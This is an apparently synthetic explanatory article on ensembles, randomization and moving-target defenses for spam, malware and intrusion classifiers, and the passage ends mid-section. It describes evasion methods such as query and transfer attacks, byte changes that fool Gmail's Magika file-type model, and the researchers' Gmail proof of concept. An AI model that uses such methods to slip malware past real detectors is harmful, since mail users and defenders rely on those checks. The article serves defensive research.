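# Ensembles, randomization and moving-target defenses for security classifiers

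## Security classifiers, evasion and the idea of denying a fixed target

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an email, a file, an app or a network flow as malicious or benign. Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors (which watch network traffic for break-ins) can all work this way. Unlike most classifiers, they face attackers who want them to be wrong. A spammer can open a mailbox with the targeted provider, send it a message, see where the message lands, change a word and try again. If the filter stays the same for months, the spammer can keep using whatever version gets through.

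Defenders have tried to take that advantage away by running several models instead of one. The models can vote on each input, the system can pick one at random to answer, or the operator can replace old models with new ones over time. How much this helps depends largely on whether an input that fools one model also fools the others.

### From features to a verdict

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the input, often recorded as yes or no. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, give the example of Drebin, a detector for Android malware. Drebin checks for features such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call in the code that reads the phone's identity number, and records the results as a long list of ones and zeros. A scoring function then turns the list into a single number. In the paper's notation,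 the detector gives a file z a score f(z) between 0 and 1 and labels the file malicious if f(z) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.

Three made-up spam filters, A, B and C, check each email for the same five yes/no features. Each filter adds up the points for the features it finds and flags the email if the total reaches 5, but the filters assign different points to the features.

| Feature of the email | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
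|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "prize" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A link's visible text differs from its real address | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sender is new to the recipient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject line is all capitals | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reply address differs from the sender's | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A scam email with all five features scores 8, and filter A flags it. Filter A also flags a school's raffle announcement, a false positive that scores 5 because it comes from a new address, contains "prize" and has a shouting subject line. Raising the threshold to 6 would let the announcement through, but the scammer could then also get through just by misspelling "prize", which lowers the scam email's score from 8 to 5.

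Real filters face the same trade-off on a larger scale. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, also adds up the scores of its rules. Biggio, Fumera and Roli ran it with 619 rules and a threshold of 5 in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), and it missed 9.78% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.15% of the legitimate mail. That imbalance makes sense, because a reader can delete a stray spam message in a second but may never learn about a lost job offer. They gave the filter one point for each correct verdict and subtracted one for each missed spam and 100 for each legitimate email lost, so one extra false positive cancels the benefit of catching about fifty extra spams. A provider that handles ten million legitimate messages a day would still misfile 15,000 of them at a rate of 0.15%.

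### Evasion by query and by transfer

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that it still works but the classifier labels it benign. To evade filter A, the scammer has to lower the message's score by four points. Writing "pr1ze" and using a matching reply address lowers it from 8 to 4 (8 − 3 − 1 = 4), and the message keeps the deceptive link that the theft depends on.

Malware authors can change a program only in limited ways to evade a classifier. If they delete a permission that an Android app needs, the app crashes. They also can't slightly change a yes/no feature, because a program either contains a given system call or it doesn't. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) therefore simulate attackers who copy features from benign programs into malicious ones.

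How an attacker finds a change that evades the classifier depends on what the attacker knows. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) lists what an attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any feedback the classifier returns.

A query attack needs only the detector's feedback. The attacker submits an input to the real detector, reads the verdict, alters the input and submits it again. In Rashid and Such's tests, the least informed attacker sees only a malicious-or-benign label, without a score, and adds randomly chosen benign features until the label flips or the query limit is reached. A long run of near-identical submissions looks unusual, so a defender may notice it.

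In a transfer attack, the attacker does most of the work out of the defender's sight. They build a substitute model that imitates the real detector, find an input that evades the substitute, and then send that input to the real detector, hoping it will evade that too. To build the substitute, they need either the defender's training data, in which case they need no queries, or enough of the detector's verdicts to label their own samples. They also need a fair idea of which features the detector uses. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that this knowledge is critical. In the toy filter, for example, the scammer would learn nothing about the word "prize" from a substitute that used only message length and time of day. Transferability is the share of inputs built to evade one model that also evade another.

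### Why a fixed detector helps the attacker

An unchanging detector's verdicts stay valid, so an attacker can accumulate them. The scammer who finds that dropping "prize" gets a message past filter A only if the reply address is also fixed has learned something about the filter's weights. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out that the number of probes needed varies greatly with what the attacker knows. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of decision boundary the detector uses might need a number proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. They recommend assuming that attackers know the algorithm.

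A copy of a fixed detector also stays accurate. Gmail uses a model named Magika to identify the type of an attached file and route it to the right specialist malware scanner, and Google had published Magika as open source. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that the public version had the same parameters as the production version, so they could prepare the whole attack on their own machine. Changing 13 bytes of a malware file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, though they showed evasion of the full Gmail pipeline only as a proof of concept. Google has since put a hardened version into production.

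Once the scammer has a template that scores 4, they can reuse it to email a million people. Barreno and colleagues similarly point out that when intrusion detectors share one global set of rules, an attacker with access to the public classifier can test an intrusion beforehand and know that it will pass at every site. However, shared rules pick up new attacks faster than a detector that each site trains alone.

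### Three ways to avoid one fixed target

Suppose the defender now has filters A, B and C, and the scammer sends the edited message, which omits "prize" and has a matching reply address. Filter A gives it 4 points and lets it pass. Filters B and C each give it 5 points and flag it.

In a static ensemble, all three filters score every email and a fixed rule combines their verdicts, so the same email always gets the same result. Under a majority rule, two flags out of three are enough to reject the message.

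A randomized detector picks one of the three filters at random for each query. The edited message passes when the detector picks A, which happens a third of the time. The scammer can no longer learn much from a single verdict, but one who needs only one delivery can keep resending the message.

A defender who replaces filters over time might run filter A until November 1 and then switch to filter B. The defender could also switch after a set number of queries or on signs of probing. The edited message gets through every time until the switch and is blocked every time after it.

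Other edits to the same scam fare differently:

| What the scammer changes | Majority vote of A, B and C | Random draw for each query | A replaced by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prize" and reply address | Never passes | Passes 1 time in 3 | Passes until the switch |
| "Prize" and capitals | Always passes | Passes 2 times in 3 | Passes until the switch |
| "Prize", capitals and reply address | Always passes | Always passes | Always passes |

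The middle row shows that a static ensemble is still a fixed target, though a more complicated one. The scammer can study it at leisure and reuse whatever works. The bottom row shows the basic limit of the whole approach. The same three changes beat each filter on its own, so no arrangement of these filters would stop that message. The defender still gains something, because beating all three filters takes three changes, while beating filter A alone took two. The hardness of evasion is the expected minimum number of features an attacker must change.

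Rashid and Such classify defenses by whether their prediction for a given input can change. A *static* defense always returns the same prediction for the same input. A *dynamic* defense may return a different prediction later, as the randomized detector does. A *hybrid* defense returns the same prediction until some condition is met, such as a query budget running out, and then changes. Replacing the classifier over time fits the hybrid category, since the condition can be a date instead of a query count.

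### What to move, how and when

Randomized detectors and scheduled replacement are both forms of moving-target defense, an idea from network security. The standard example is a server that keeps changing its network address, so that what an attacker learns by scanning it soon goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) identifies forerunners in 1970s fault-tolerant computing, when engineers ran several versions of the same program side by side. It credits a US government research programme with making the concept prominent in 2009. The survey divides the design of such a defense into three decisions: what to move, how to move it and when.

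A moving-target defense for a classifier can change the whole model, its features, its weights or its threshold. Cho and colleagues add that the number of possible values must be vast, or the attacker will simply guess. Classifiers have trouble meeting this condition because a defender may have only three or ten good models. These are all trained to recognise the same spam, so an attacker who knows one can infer quite a lot about the others. A server, by contrast, can hop among thousands of addresses, and knowing today's address doesn't help an attacker predict tomorrow's.

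They distinguish three ways to move the target: shuffling (rearranging or randomizing the parts), diversity (different implementations of the same function) and redundancy (spare copies). These depend on each other. Shuffling achieves little when there are only one or two kinds of component to shuffle. For example, choosing at random among ten near-copies of filter A is much the same as always using filter A. Redundancy without diversity can even give attackers additional ways in.

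A move can follow a clock, an event such as an intrusion alert, or both. Long intervals leave the attacker time to study the system and use what they learn, while short ones cost money and disturb the service even when nobody is attacking. Cho and colleagues favour a fixed clock when the defender knows little about what attackers are doing, and alerts once the defender can recognise attacks reliably. (They call the combination of clock and alerts "hybrid", which is a different meaning from Rashid and Such's.)

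Simulated attacks on power grids provide some direct evidence that accumulated observations matter. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) covers attackers who feed false measurements to a grid's control system and learn from past readings how to avoid its checks. Detection fell as the attackers collected more readings. It fell most sharply when the defender chose its moves by a cost-benefit rule, and stayed substantially higher when the defender picked at random from a varied set. Grid measurements follow physical laws that emails don't, so the result supports the reasoning but is a poor guide to how large the effect would be for spam.

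### Origins of the idea

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley proposed randomizing a learning system, mainly to defend against an attacker who corrupts the training data to shift the decision boundary past one particular input. If the boundary's position is partly random and the attacker gets imperfect feedback, shifting it far enough takes more work. They also listed randomization as a defense against an attacker who probes a finished model for a particular intrusion that it will let through. They acknowledged that these ideas were speculative, that randomization would raise the system's ordinary error rate, and that the right amount of it was an open problem.

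The 2008 paper by Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari gave a formal argument for randomization. Suppose an attacker gains 5 units from getting a message past the filter, and the defender uses one of two filters with equal probability. A small edit takes 3 units of effort and beats only the first filter, while a larger edit takes 6 and beats both. An attacker who knows that the first filter is running makes the small edit, for a net gain of 2. One who doesn't know which filter is running expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the small edit and 5 − 6 = −1 from the larger one, and so leaves the message alone. Randomization would not deter an attacker who stood to gain 8, because the larger edit would then yield a certain net gain of 2.

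They then tried the idea on SpamAssassin, using 100 alternative sets of rule weights. With no attack, the average set missed 0.97% of spam. The miss rate rose to 19.55% when the attacker knew which set was running, and to 11.21% when the attacker knew all 100 sets but not which one the defender had drawn. The false-positive rate was 0.69% throughout, over four times that of the default configuration.

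Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker, who could lower any rule's score at will without having to write a real email that did so. But the game lasted a single round, and the attacker could not send test messages and see the results. Such tests might have revealed which set was in use, so the drop from 19.55% to 11.21% measures the benefit of secrecy before the attacker has learned anything about that choice.

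The same three researchers used SpamAssassin as their test case again in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009). Their *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010) examined whether training models on random samples of the data or random subsets of the features makes them harder to manipulate. Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, returned to randomization in 2016 as a way to hide information about the classifier. Work on defenses that change during operation came later and is still patchy. Rashid and Such published what they describe as the first evaluation of several such defenses for malware detection, and found that attackers could evade them. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes choosing a defense separately for each input, reports that its authors knew of no earlier work on dynamic defense against adversarial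 attacks for intrusion detectors based on machine learning.

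## Checking whether candidate models share weaknesses

Before building a system from several trained models, a defender can check whether they fail on the same inputs. The defender attacks each model separately, then tries every successful input on the other models. The results go in a cross-evasion table, where the cell in row i and column j is the share of inputs made to evade model i that also evade model j.

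### Filling and reading the table

Take filters A, B and C again, with the scam email that scores 8 on each. The scammer has to keep the deceptive link but can change the word "prize", the capitals, the reply address and the sender (by writing from a hijacked account that the recipient knows). An edit beats a filter if it removes at least four points. Three edits beat filter A without any unnecessary change, three beat B and four beat C. Trying each of them on the other filters gives this table:

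| Edits made to evade | Also evade A | Also evade B | Also evade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A (3 edits) | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Filter B (3 edits) | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter C (4 edits) | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Each row shows how well attacks on one filter carry over to the others, and each column shows how exposed one filter is to attacks made on the others. Filter B is the least exposed, since no edit made against A works on it and only one in four made against C does. But B is also the best filter for the scammer to practise on, because an edit large enough to beat B beats C every time and A two times in three. A and B would look like an excellent pair from the first row alone, because that row leaves out the attacks made on B that also beat A.

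Most of the work is in creating the attacks, and the defender needs only one set per model. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, altered 2,000 fake images to evade each of 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces. For each attack method, those 60 sets of images gave them results for 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors. They counted only images that the second detector had caught before the attack, because images it already missed would have looked like successful transfers. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, used a stricter rule for Android malware and kept only the samples that every classifier caught. A measured transfer rate of 20% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if it is based on 1,000 inputs, but could be off by 11 points if it is based on 50.

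Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that a model labels correctly, doesn't show whether two filters share weaknesses. A copy of filter A has the same accuracy as A and fails on every edit that beats A, while a different filter with the same accuracy might resist all of those edits. Even comparing which ordinary emails each filter gets wrong would reveal little, because the attacker creates inputs that aren't in the test set.

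### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a defender runs five models and flags an input if at least one model flags it, so an attacker has to evade all five. If 30% of the attacker's inputs evade each model, and the models fail independently, then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, evade all five. Out of 10,000 malicious files, about 24 would get through.

Now suppose that 15% of the inputs exploit a weakness that all five members share, such as malicious code in a part of the file that none of them reads. At least 1,500 of the 10,000 files then get through. For each member's total miss rate to stay at 30%, it must miss about 17.6% of the remaining inputs (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.30). If those misses are independent, only about 0.015% of all inputs (0.85 × 0.176⁵) would get past all five members without using the shared weakness. Going from five members to ten would cut the rate calculated under full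 independence from 0.24% to 0.0006%, but the shared weakness would still let 15% of the inputs through.

The defender could predict this from the table by trying one pool of attack inputs on all five members. If the members fail independently, an input that beats one member beats any other 30% of the time, so every cell off the diagonal would be about 30%. With the shared weakness, those cells would be about 59%.

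However, the table compares models two at a time, so it can't give the floor. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 attack inputs. In one case, ten inputs evade all three models, and each model misses ten more that both others catch. In another, no input evades all three, but each pair of models shares ten misses. Every off-diagonal cell is 50% in both cases, yet an any-vote rule lets ten inputs through in the first and none in the second. The defender should therefore keep the result for each input and count how many evade every candidate.

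### Why the same input fools different models

Candidate models can share weaknesses because they use the same features or training labels. If every candidate uses only an Android app's permissions and system calls, they will all miss malicious behaviour that leaves no trace there. McFadden and colleagues labelled apps with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, and counted an app as malicious if at least two scanners flagged it. A malicious app that only one scanner flagged would be labelled benign in every training set, and every model trained on those labels would tend to miss similar apps.

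Models trained on the same task also tend to learn similar boundaries between malicious and benign inputs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains how this helps an attacker. The explanation starts from the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is for a given input. To evade the model, the attacker changes a malicious input to increase the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each feature changes, so it gives the most effective direction for the change.

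An attacker who has only a substitute model follows the substitute's gradient. If the change has size ε, the loss of the real detector rises by approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε × S × R

where S is the length of the real detector's gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R is 1 when the gradients point the same way, in which case the transfer attack does as much damage as a direct one, and 0 when they are at right angles. S depends on the target alone: a detector that reacts sharply to small changes is easy to hit from almost any substitute. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, which is how much the substitute's loss varies when the attacker retrains it on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run that no other model has.

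For a filter that adds up points, the gradient is the list of points. In the table, edits made against filter A transfer to C rather than B, although the cosine predicts better transfer to B (0.81) than to C (0.69). This happens because B puts three of its eight points on the deceptive link, which the scammer can't remove. The formula ignores such limits, and malware authors face many of them.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits and on Drebin's Android data. They trained the substitutes and targets on different samples and never queried the targets. Attacks did transfer better when the substitute's and target's gradients were more closely aligned. They also trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, with similar accuracy on clean data. The simpler versions were harder to evade and, on average, made better substitutes. On the digits, substitutes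 trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, which suggests that keeping the training data secret may not be enough to protect a classifier.

Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, did badly on the digits and much better on the malware. The attack on the digits altered nearly every pixel, so it changed at least one feature used by each tree. The attack on the malware could add at most 30 features, and rarely changed features used by all the trees.

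Later work by Mamede and colleagues found that which similarities matter most depends on the attack. They compared detectors that differed in one respect and matched in the others. Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, using exactly the same network design raised transfer by 22 percentage points, more than any other shared trait. Under an attack built to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, the largest effects came from sharing pretraining data (21 points) and final training data (19 points). The second attack would therefore keep much of its success against five different network designs trained on the same images.

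### Measured transfer between malware detectors

McFadden and colleagues tested seven Android malware classifiers with three feature sets and training data from two different years. This gave 42 versions of the target detector and 42 of the substitute used to train the attack, or 1,764 combinations. Their attack program, REPLICANT, trains on the substitute to learn which pieces of benign code to add to a malicious app and when to submit the app to the target. It can query the target up to twenty times per app and receives only a label each time.

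REPLICANT succeeded 96.6% of the time when the substitute and target had the same design, feature set and training period, and 78.8% of the time on average over all combinations, so differences between the models hindered the attacker only a little. These rates differ from those in a cross-evasion table because REPLICANT gets twenty tries and adapts each app to the target. Its success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than when McFadden and colleagues reused the finished apps that had beaten the substitute. A table built from finished files will therefore understate the threat from an attacker who has learned how to make new ones.

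Two of their comparisons can help in choosing an attack for the table. A version of the program that chose its additions and when to submit at random still evaded the target 59.4% of the time over all combinations. Much of what these detectors share is therefore a crude weakness to added benign code, which even a simple attack can find. But a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. An established attack called APG, which ranks additions by their effect on the substitute's score, beat a classifier called DRMD only 25.2% of the time, even with a substitute of the same design. REPLICANT beat it 90.2% of the time. A defender who had filled the table using only APG would have picked DRMD as one of the strongest members of the ensemble.

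For Windows malware, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, tried one pair of models, a neural network as the substitute and a random forest as the target. The forest used 30 numerical features of each file. It caught 89% of the malware before the attack and 48% under the most successful one, even though the substitute was only 74% accurate on clean files. An attack that changed the features in a single step raised the forest's error rate to as much as 52.9%, while one that took ten smaller steps reached 45.2%. (The forest's error rate without any attack was 11.8%.)

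Alevcan and colleagues think the ten-step attack overfits the substitute, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding about quirks of one training run. But the ten-step changes were also about a fifth smaller overall, which may account for some of the gap. Alevcan and colleagues changed the numbers that describe a file without building working programs that had those numbers, so they treat their results as an upper bound. They also report a "transferability score" of 0.80, which is the error rate on the forest divided by the error rate on the substitute. This score doesn't track whether the same files fooled both models, so it can't go into a cross-evasion table.

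Rullo (2026) reports a far lower transfer rate in *Phantomware*, which presents a method for teaching a detector to recognize new malware families from a handful of samples. He made files that evade MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and tested them on versions of MalConv retrained with his method. The retrained versions caught 1,886 of the 1,961 files, so only about 4% transferred. This is surprising because he had retrained only the last layer, leaving the models otherwise identical.

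I wouldn't take it as evidence that close relatives make a good ensemble.

The retrained versions had become more likely to call any file malicious, and their false-positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Rullo also counted an attack as successful once MalConv's estimated probability of malware fell below one half. Many of the files may have been only just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary is enough to catch them. Demontis and colleagues point out that attacks pushed further past the boundary transfer better.

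Because these results range from 4% to around half, a defender can infer little from them about other models, and even a carefully measured average can understate the risk. Over all the pairs that Mamede and colleagues tested, mean transfer was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. When they took the most successful version of each image, leaving out every substitute that had the target's network design or its full set of fake training images, mean success rose to 64.48%. Their selection rules imply a choice among 60 to 80 versions of each image, so an attacker would need that many tries or a good way to guess which version works. Images also allow tiny changes that programs don't. Still, low transfer rates from individual substitutes can add up to a high risk if different substitutes fool the target on different inputs.

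### One file-type model in front of Gmail's scanners

Gmail uses a model called Magika to route attachments to its malware scanners. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the file can go to a scanner that isn't built for PDFs. A comparison of the scanners alone would have missed this weak point, and an error by Magika could undermine all of them even if they had no weakness in common. A defender should therefore fill the table with verdicts from the whole system.

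Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. Changing five bytes fooled it on 90% of them, though some of those changes would have broken the file. The 13-byte figure comes from a stricter test on seven common formats, in which they changed only bytes the format leaves free, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive.

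Getting malware through Gmail itself took more preparation. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and disguised it from older file-type tools as well. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The message arrived, and the file opened normally on Ubuntu. On some other systems, the recipient might have had to restore the extension by hand.

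The simplest remedy was to retrain the production model and keep the new version private. With ten changed bytes, attacks made on one retrained copy worked on another only 35% of the time. That rate alone is not enough to show that an ensemble of retrained copies is diverse, because an attacker can also train several copies and search for changes that fool all of them at once. As Nasr and colleagues added copies, the attack's success rate against the unseen model approached that of a direct attack. Hiding which bytes the model reads failed in the same way, since an attacker who trained enough substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time.

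They also trained the private model on attacked files. Training it against ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it against fifteen-byte changes lowered that accuracy to below 90%. Files with larger changes still evaded the model.

The defense Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs ten or more. With one round, changing a byte affects its neighbours unpredictably, but the model can still learn to recognise file types. More rounds made the model much less accurate. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models, each with its own key, and the attacker still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

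A secret key doesn't protect a model against someone who obtains both the key and the model, and an attacker who can query the deployed model directly does better than one who relies on transfer. Changing a large number of bytes, even at random, can also fool a keyed model. Malware authors can often do this, because they can rewrite any number of bytes in a comment without changing what the program does. Within those limits, models with different keys shared far fewer weaknesses than models that differed only in their random starting point, so separate keys might be one way to make the members of an ensemble differ. Nasr and colleagues tested the keys on single models, not on such an ensemble.

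## Building different models from subsets of features and data

To make models differ, most defenders would start with the features and training data they already have rather than secret keys. They can give each model its own features, train the models on different samples of the data, or use several learning algorithms. Each choice changes how an attacker has to modify a malicious input, though some change it very little.

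### Giving each member its own features

Filters A, B and C all use the same five features, so a single set of three edits can beat all of them. Suppose instead that one filter checks only an email's wording and another checks only its links and addresses. If the system flags an email whenever either filter does (the any-vote rule), the scammer has to change both the wording and the addresses, because misspelling "prize" has no effect on the second filter.

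Some established tools, including SpamAssassin, already combine many separate tests. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, raises an alarm if a network packet matches any of its tests. In their chapter on hard-to-evade systems, Biggio and colleagues pointed out that this design makes it easy to add tests for new attacks and drop old ones. But they also noted that the claim that it is harder to evade was based on intuition and some experiments, with no formal argument.

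Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, proposed a measure called hardness of evasion. It is the minimum number of features an attacker must change to evade the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs. An input that the classifier already misses counts as zero. They assume that the attacker knows every feature and can change any of them with some effort, so the defender aims to make the attacker change as many as possible.

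### Calculating the hardness of evasion

Take a single classifier with n yes/no features, each worth one point, and a threshold of t points. A malicious email with k features gets flagged if k is at least t. The attacker can leave t − 1 features in place and must remove the other k − t + 1. If each feature appears in a malicious email with probability p, independently of the others, then the hardness of evasion is

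H₁ = Σ (k − t + 1) × C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The part after the first bracket is the probability that an email has exactly k features.

Now divide the features equally among N members, so that each has m = n/N of them, and give each member a threshold of t′. Under the any-vote rule, the attacker must get the email past every member that flags it. No feature belongs to two members, so a change that helps with one is useless against the others and the numbers of changes add up:

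H_N = N × Σ (k − t′ + 1) × C(m, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t′ to k = m

Six features are few enough to do this by hand. If each appears independently in half of all malicious emails, the 64 possible combinations are equally likely. Twenty of them have three features, fifteen have four, six have five and one has all six. With a threshold of 3, the single classifier's hardness is (1 × 20 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 64, or about 1.13.

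Two members with three features each and a threshold of 2 do slightly better, with a total hardness of 1.25. Each member has eight possible feature combinations. Three of these have two features and one has all three, so each member's hardness is (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 0.625.

However, if each feature appears in a tenth of legitimate emails, the two-member system wrongly flags 5.5% of them, compared with 1.6% for the single classifier. Lowering the single classifier's threshold to 2 would raise its hardness to about 2.0, but it would then wrongly flag 11.4%. Because a defender can always make evasion harder by flagging more mail, a fair comparison has to use the same false-positive rate for both systems.

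Biggio and colleagues compared the designs using 300 features, each present in 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail. They reported that ensembles of two to five members were less accurate than the single classifier but harder to evade. The formulas don't seem to support the claim that the ensembles were harder to evade. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the single classifier needs a threshold of about 60 features. The average spam email has 75, so the attacker must remove about 16.

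Two members with 150 features each would need thresholds of about 35, because each can cause only half of the allowed false positives. The attacker can then leave 34 features in each half, or 68 in total, and has to remove only about 9 on average. Splitting up equally useful features therefore makes evasion easier. A count based on fewer features is noisier, so each member needs a higher threshold relative to its number of features.

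But in real filters, some features are much more useful than others. If a single model gives most of its weight to a few features, the attacker can beat it by changing just those. In that case, dividing the features among several models might help a great deal.

### The SpamAssassin test

Biggio and colleagues also tested the idea on TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 real emails from 2007, about two thirds of them spam. They used SpamAssassin's tests as features, and had 549 after discarding those that gave the same result for every message. They used the first 10,000 emails to train SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier, which judges a message by its words, and the next 10,000 to train the classifiers that combine the tests. These were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which learn how many points to give each feature, much as in the toy filters. The researchers measured the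 results on the remaining 55,419 emails.

Each ensemble's features were divided at random into equal groups, and the ensemble flagged an email if any member classifier flagged it. Each classifier's threshold was set to keep its own false-positive rate below 1%.

| Design | Features to change | False positives | Missed spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.37 | 0.61% | 3.63% |
| Three members | 3.01 | 0.62% | 5.20% |
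| Ten members | 3.25 | 0.97% | 5.69% |

An ensemble of three models made evasion more than twice as hard with almost no change in false positives, but it would let through about 1,570 more of every 100,000 ordinary spam messages. That increase isn't worth accepting if few spammers adapt their messages to the filter, but it may be if most do.

Going from one member to three added 1.64 to the hardness, but going from three to ten added only 0.24. The results for ten members varied from run to run by about that much. The false-positive rate also rose by more than half, which accounts for at least some of the increase in hardness. Any system that uses the any-vote rule faces the problem of keeping false alarms down as it adds members.

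The single model was probably so easy to beat because its weights were very uneven. In their later journal article, Biggio and colleagues explain that only nine of SpamAssassin's tests separate spam from legitimate mail very well, and all nine report the output of the text classifier. A learning algorithm is therefore likely to give large weights to these nine tests and very small weights to the rest. In the ensembles, the text classifier was a separate member and the other members had to learn from the features they received, so an attacker who fooled the text classifier still had to contend with the others.

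Counting features also treats every change as equally hard. Misspelling a word takes a second, but building up a good reputation for a new sending address can take weeks, so three easy changes may take a spammer less effort than one hard one. A single action can also change several features, as when switching to a different mailing program alters several details of the message header. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that some features are harder to change than others but say that the difference is often very hard to quantify. A defender who can make even rough estimates could add up the effort the changes require instead of counting them.

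### Spreading the weight with random subsets

Dividing the features into separate groups leaves each member with less information. In the random subspace method, each member gets a random selection of the features, perhaps half of them, and the selections can overlap. Bagging keeps all the features but gives each member a different sample of the training data. If there are 20,000 training emails, the defender draws 20,000 times at random for each member, putting each email back after drawing it. Some emails appear several times in a member's sample, and about 37% don't appear at all.

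Averaging models trained on random subsets of the features can make the weights more even. Suppose two signs of spam nearly always appear together. A model trained on both might give 4 points to the first and none to the second, because the second adds almost no information. A model that lacks the first would give 4 points to the second. Averaging one model that has only the first sign with one that has only the second gives each sign 2 points. A spammer who removes the first sign then lowers the score by 2 instead of 4.

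Kolcz and Teo suggested in 2009 that a filter with more even weights would force attackers to change more features. Averaging several linear models produces another linear model, whose weight for each feature is the average of the members' weights. The defender can therefore run it as a single filter without extra computation. The attacker still has only one fixed target to study, and the defense helps because the attacker must change more features to beat it.

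Biggio and colleagues tested both methods in 2010, again on TREC 2007. They measured how evenly a model spreads its weight using

E = 2 / (n − 1) × [n − ΣF(k)], with the sum running from k = 1 to k = n

where F(k) is the share of the total weight that belongs to the k heaviest features, ignoring plus and minus signs. E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all features have the same weight. Filters A, B and C each score 0.69.

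They built two kinds of spam filter. One was a text filter with 20,000 words as its features, and the other combined the 549 SpamAssassin tests. In each case they tried ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members with various sizes of subset and sample. These are the evenness scores for linear SVMs:

| Model | Text filter | SpamAssassin tests |
|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 20 SVMs, each with a sample 30% the size of the training data | 0.27 | 0.14 |
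| 20 SVMs, each with 30% of the features | 0.25 | 0.43 |

On the text filter, bagging made both SVMs and logistic regression harder to evade. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly in the larger ensembles, but they helped the SVMs only when the attacker chose words at random. On the SpamAssassin tests, random feature subsets helped in nearly every case and bagging made little difference. The paper suggests that random feature subsets work better when a few features are much more useful than the rest, because many members then have to work without those features, whereas every member still has them under bagging.

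SpamAssassin's developers had set its weights by hand to make the filter more robust, and those weights scored 0.60 for evenness. Against attackers who could change many features, the ensembles trained on random subsets matched the manual weights and sometimes beat them. This is encouraging for defenders without years of experience tuning a filter.

The gain in evenness came with some loss of accuracy. Without an attack, the single SVM caught 98.3% of spam on average across false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, and the ensemble that scored 0.43 caught 96.8%.

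The attacker's knowledge mattered too. For the text filters based on logistic regression, whether single or in an ensemble, an attacker who knew every weight could reduce the average detection rate to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per email. An attacker with a partly wrong idea of which words mattered had to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random had to change more than 400. Bagging and random subsets made much less difference than the attacker's knowledge did. However, the simulated attackers could not send test emails, which a real spammer might use to find out which words matter.

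### Different views of network traffic

*Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, by Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006), applied the idea to payloads, the data that network packets carry. Their detector learns only from normal traffic and flags anything too different from it, so it can in principle catch new attacks.

An earlier detector of this kind, PAYL, counts how often each byte value appears in a payload. Attackers can evade it with a polymorphic blending attack, which re-encodes the malicious payload and pads it with extra bytes until the counts look normal. A version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes is vulnerable to the same attack.

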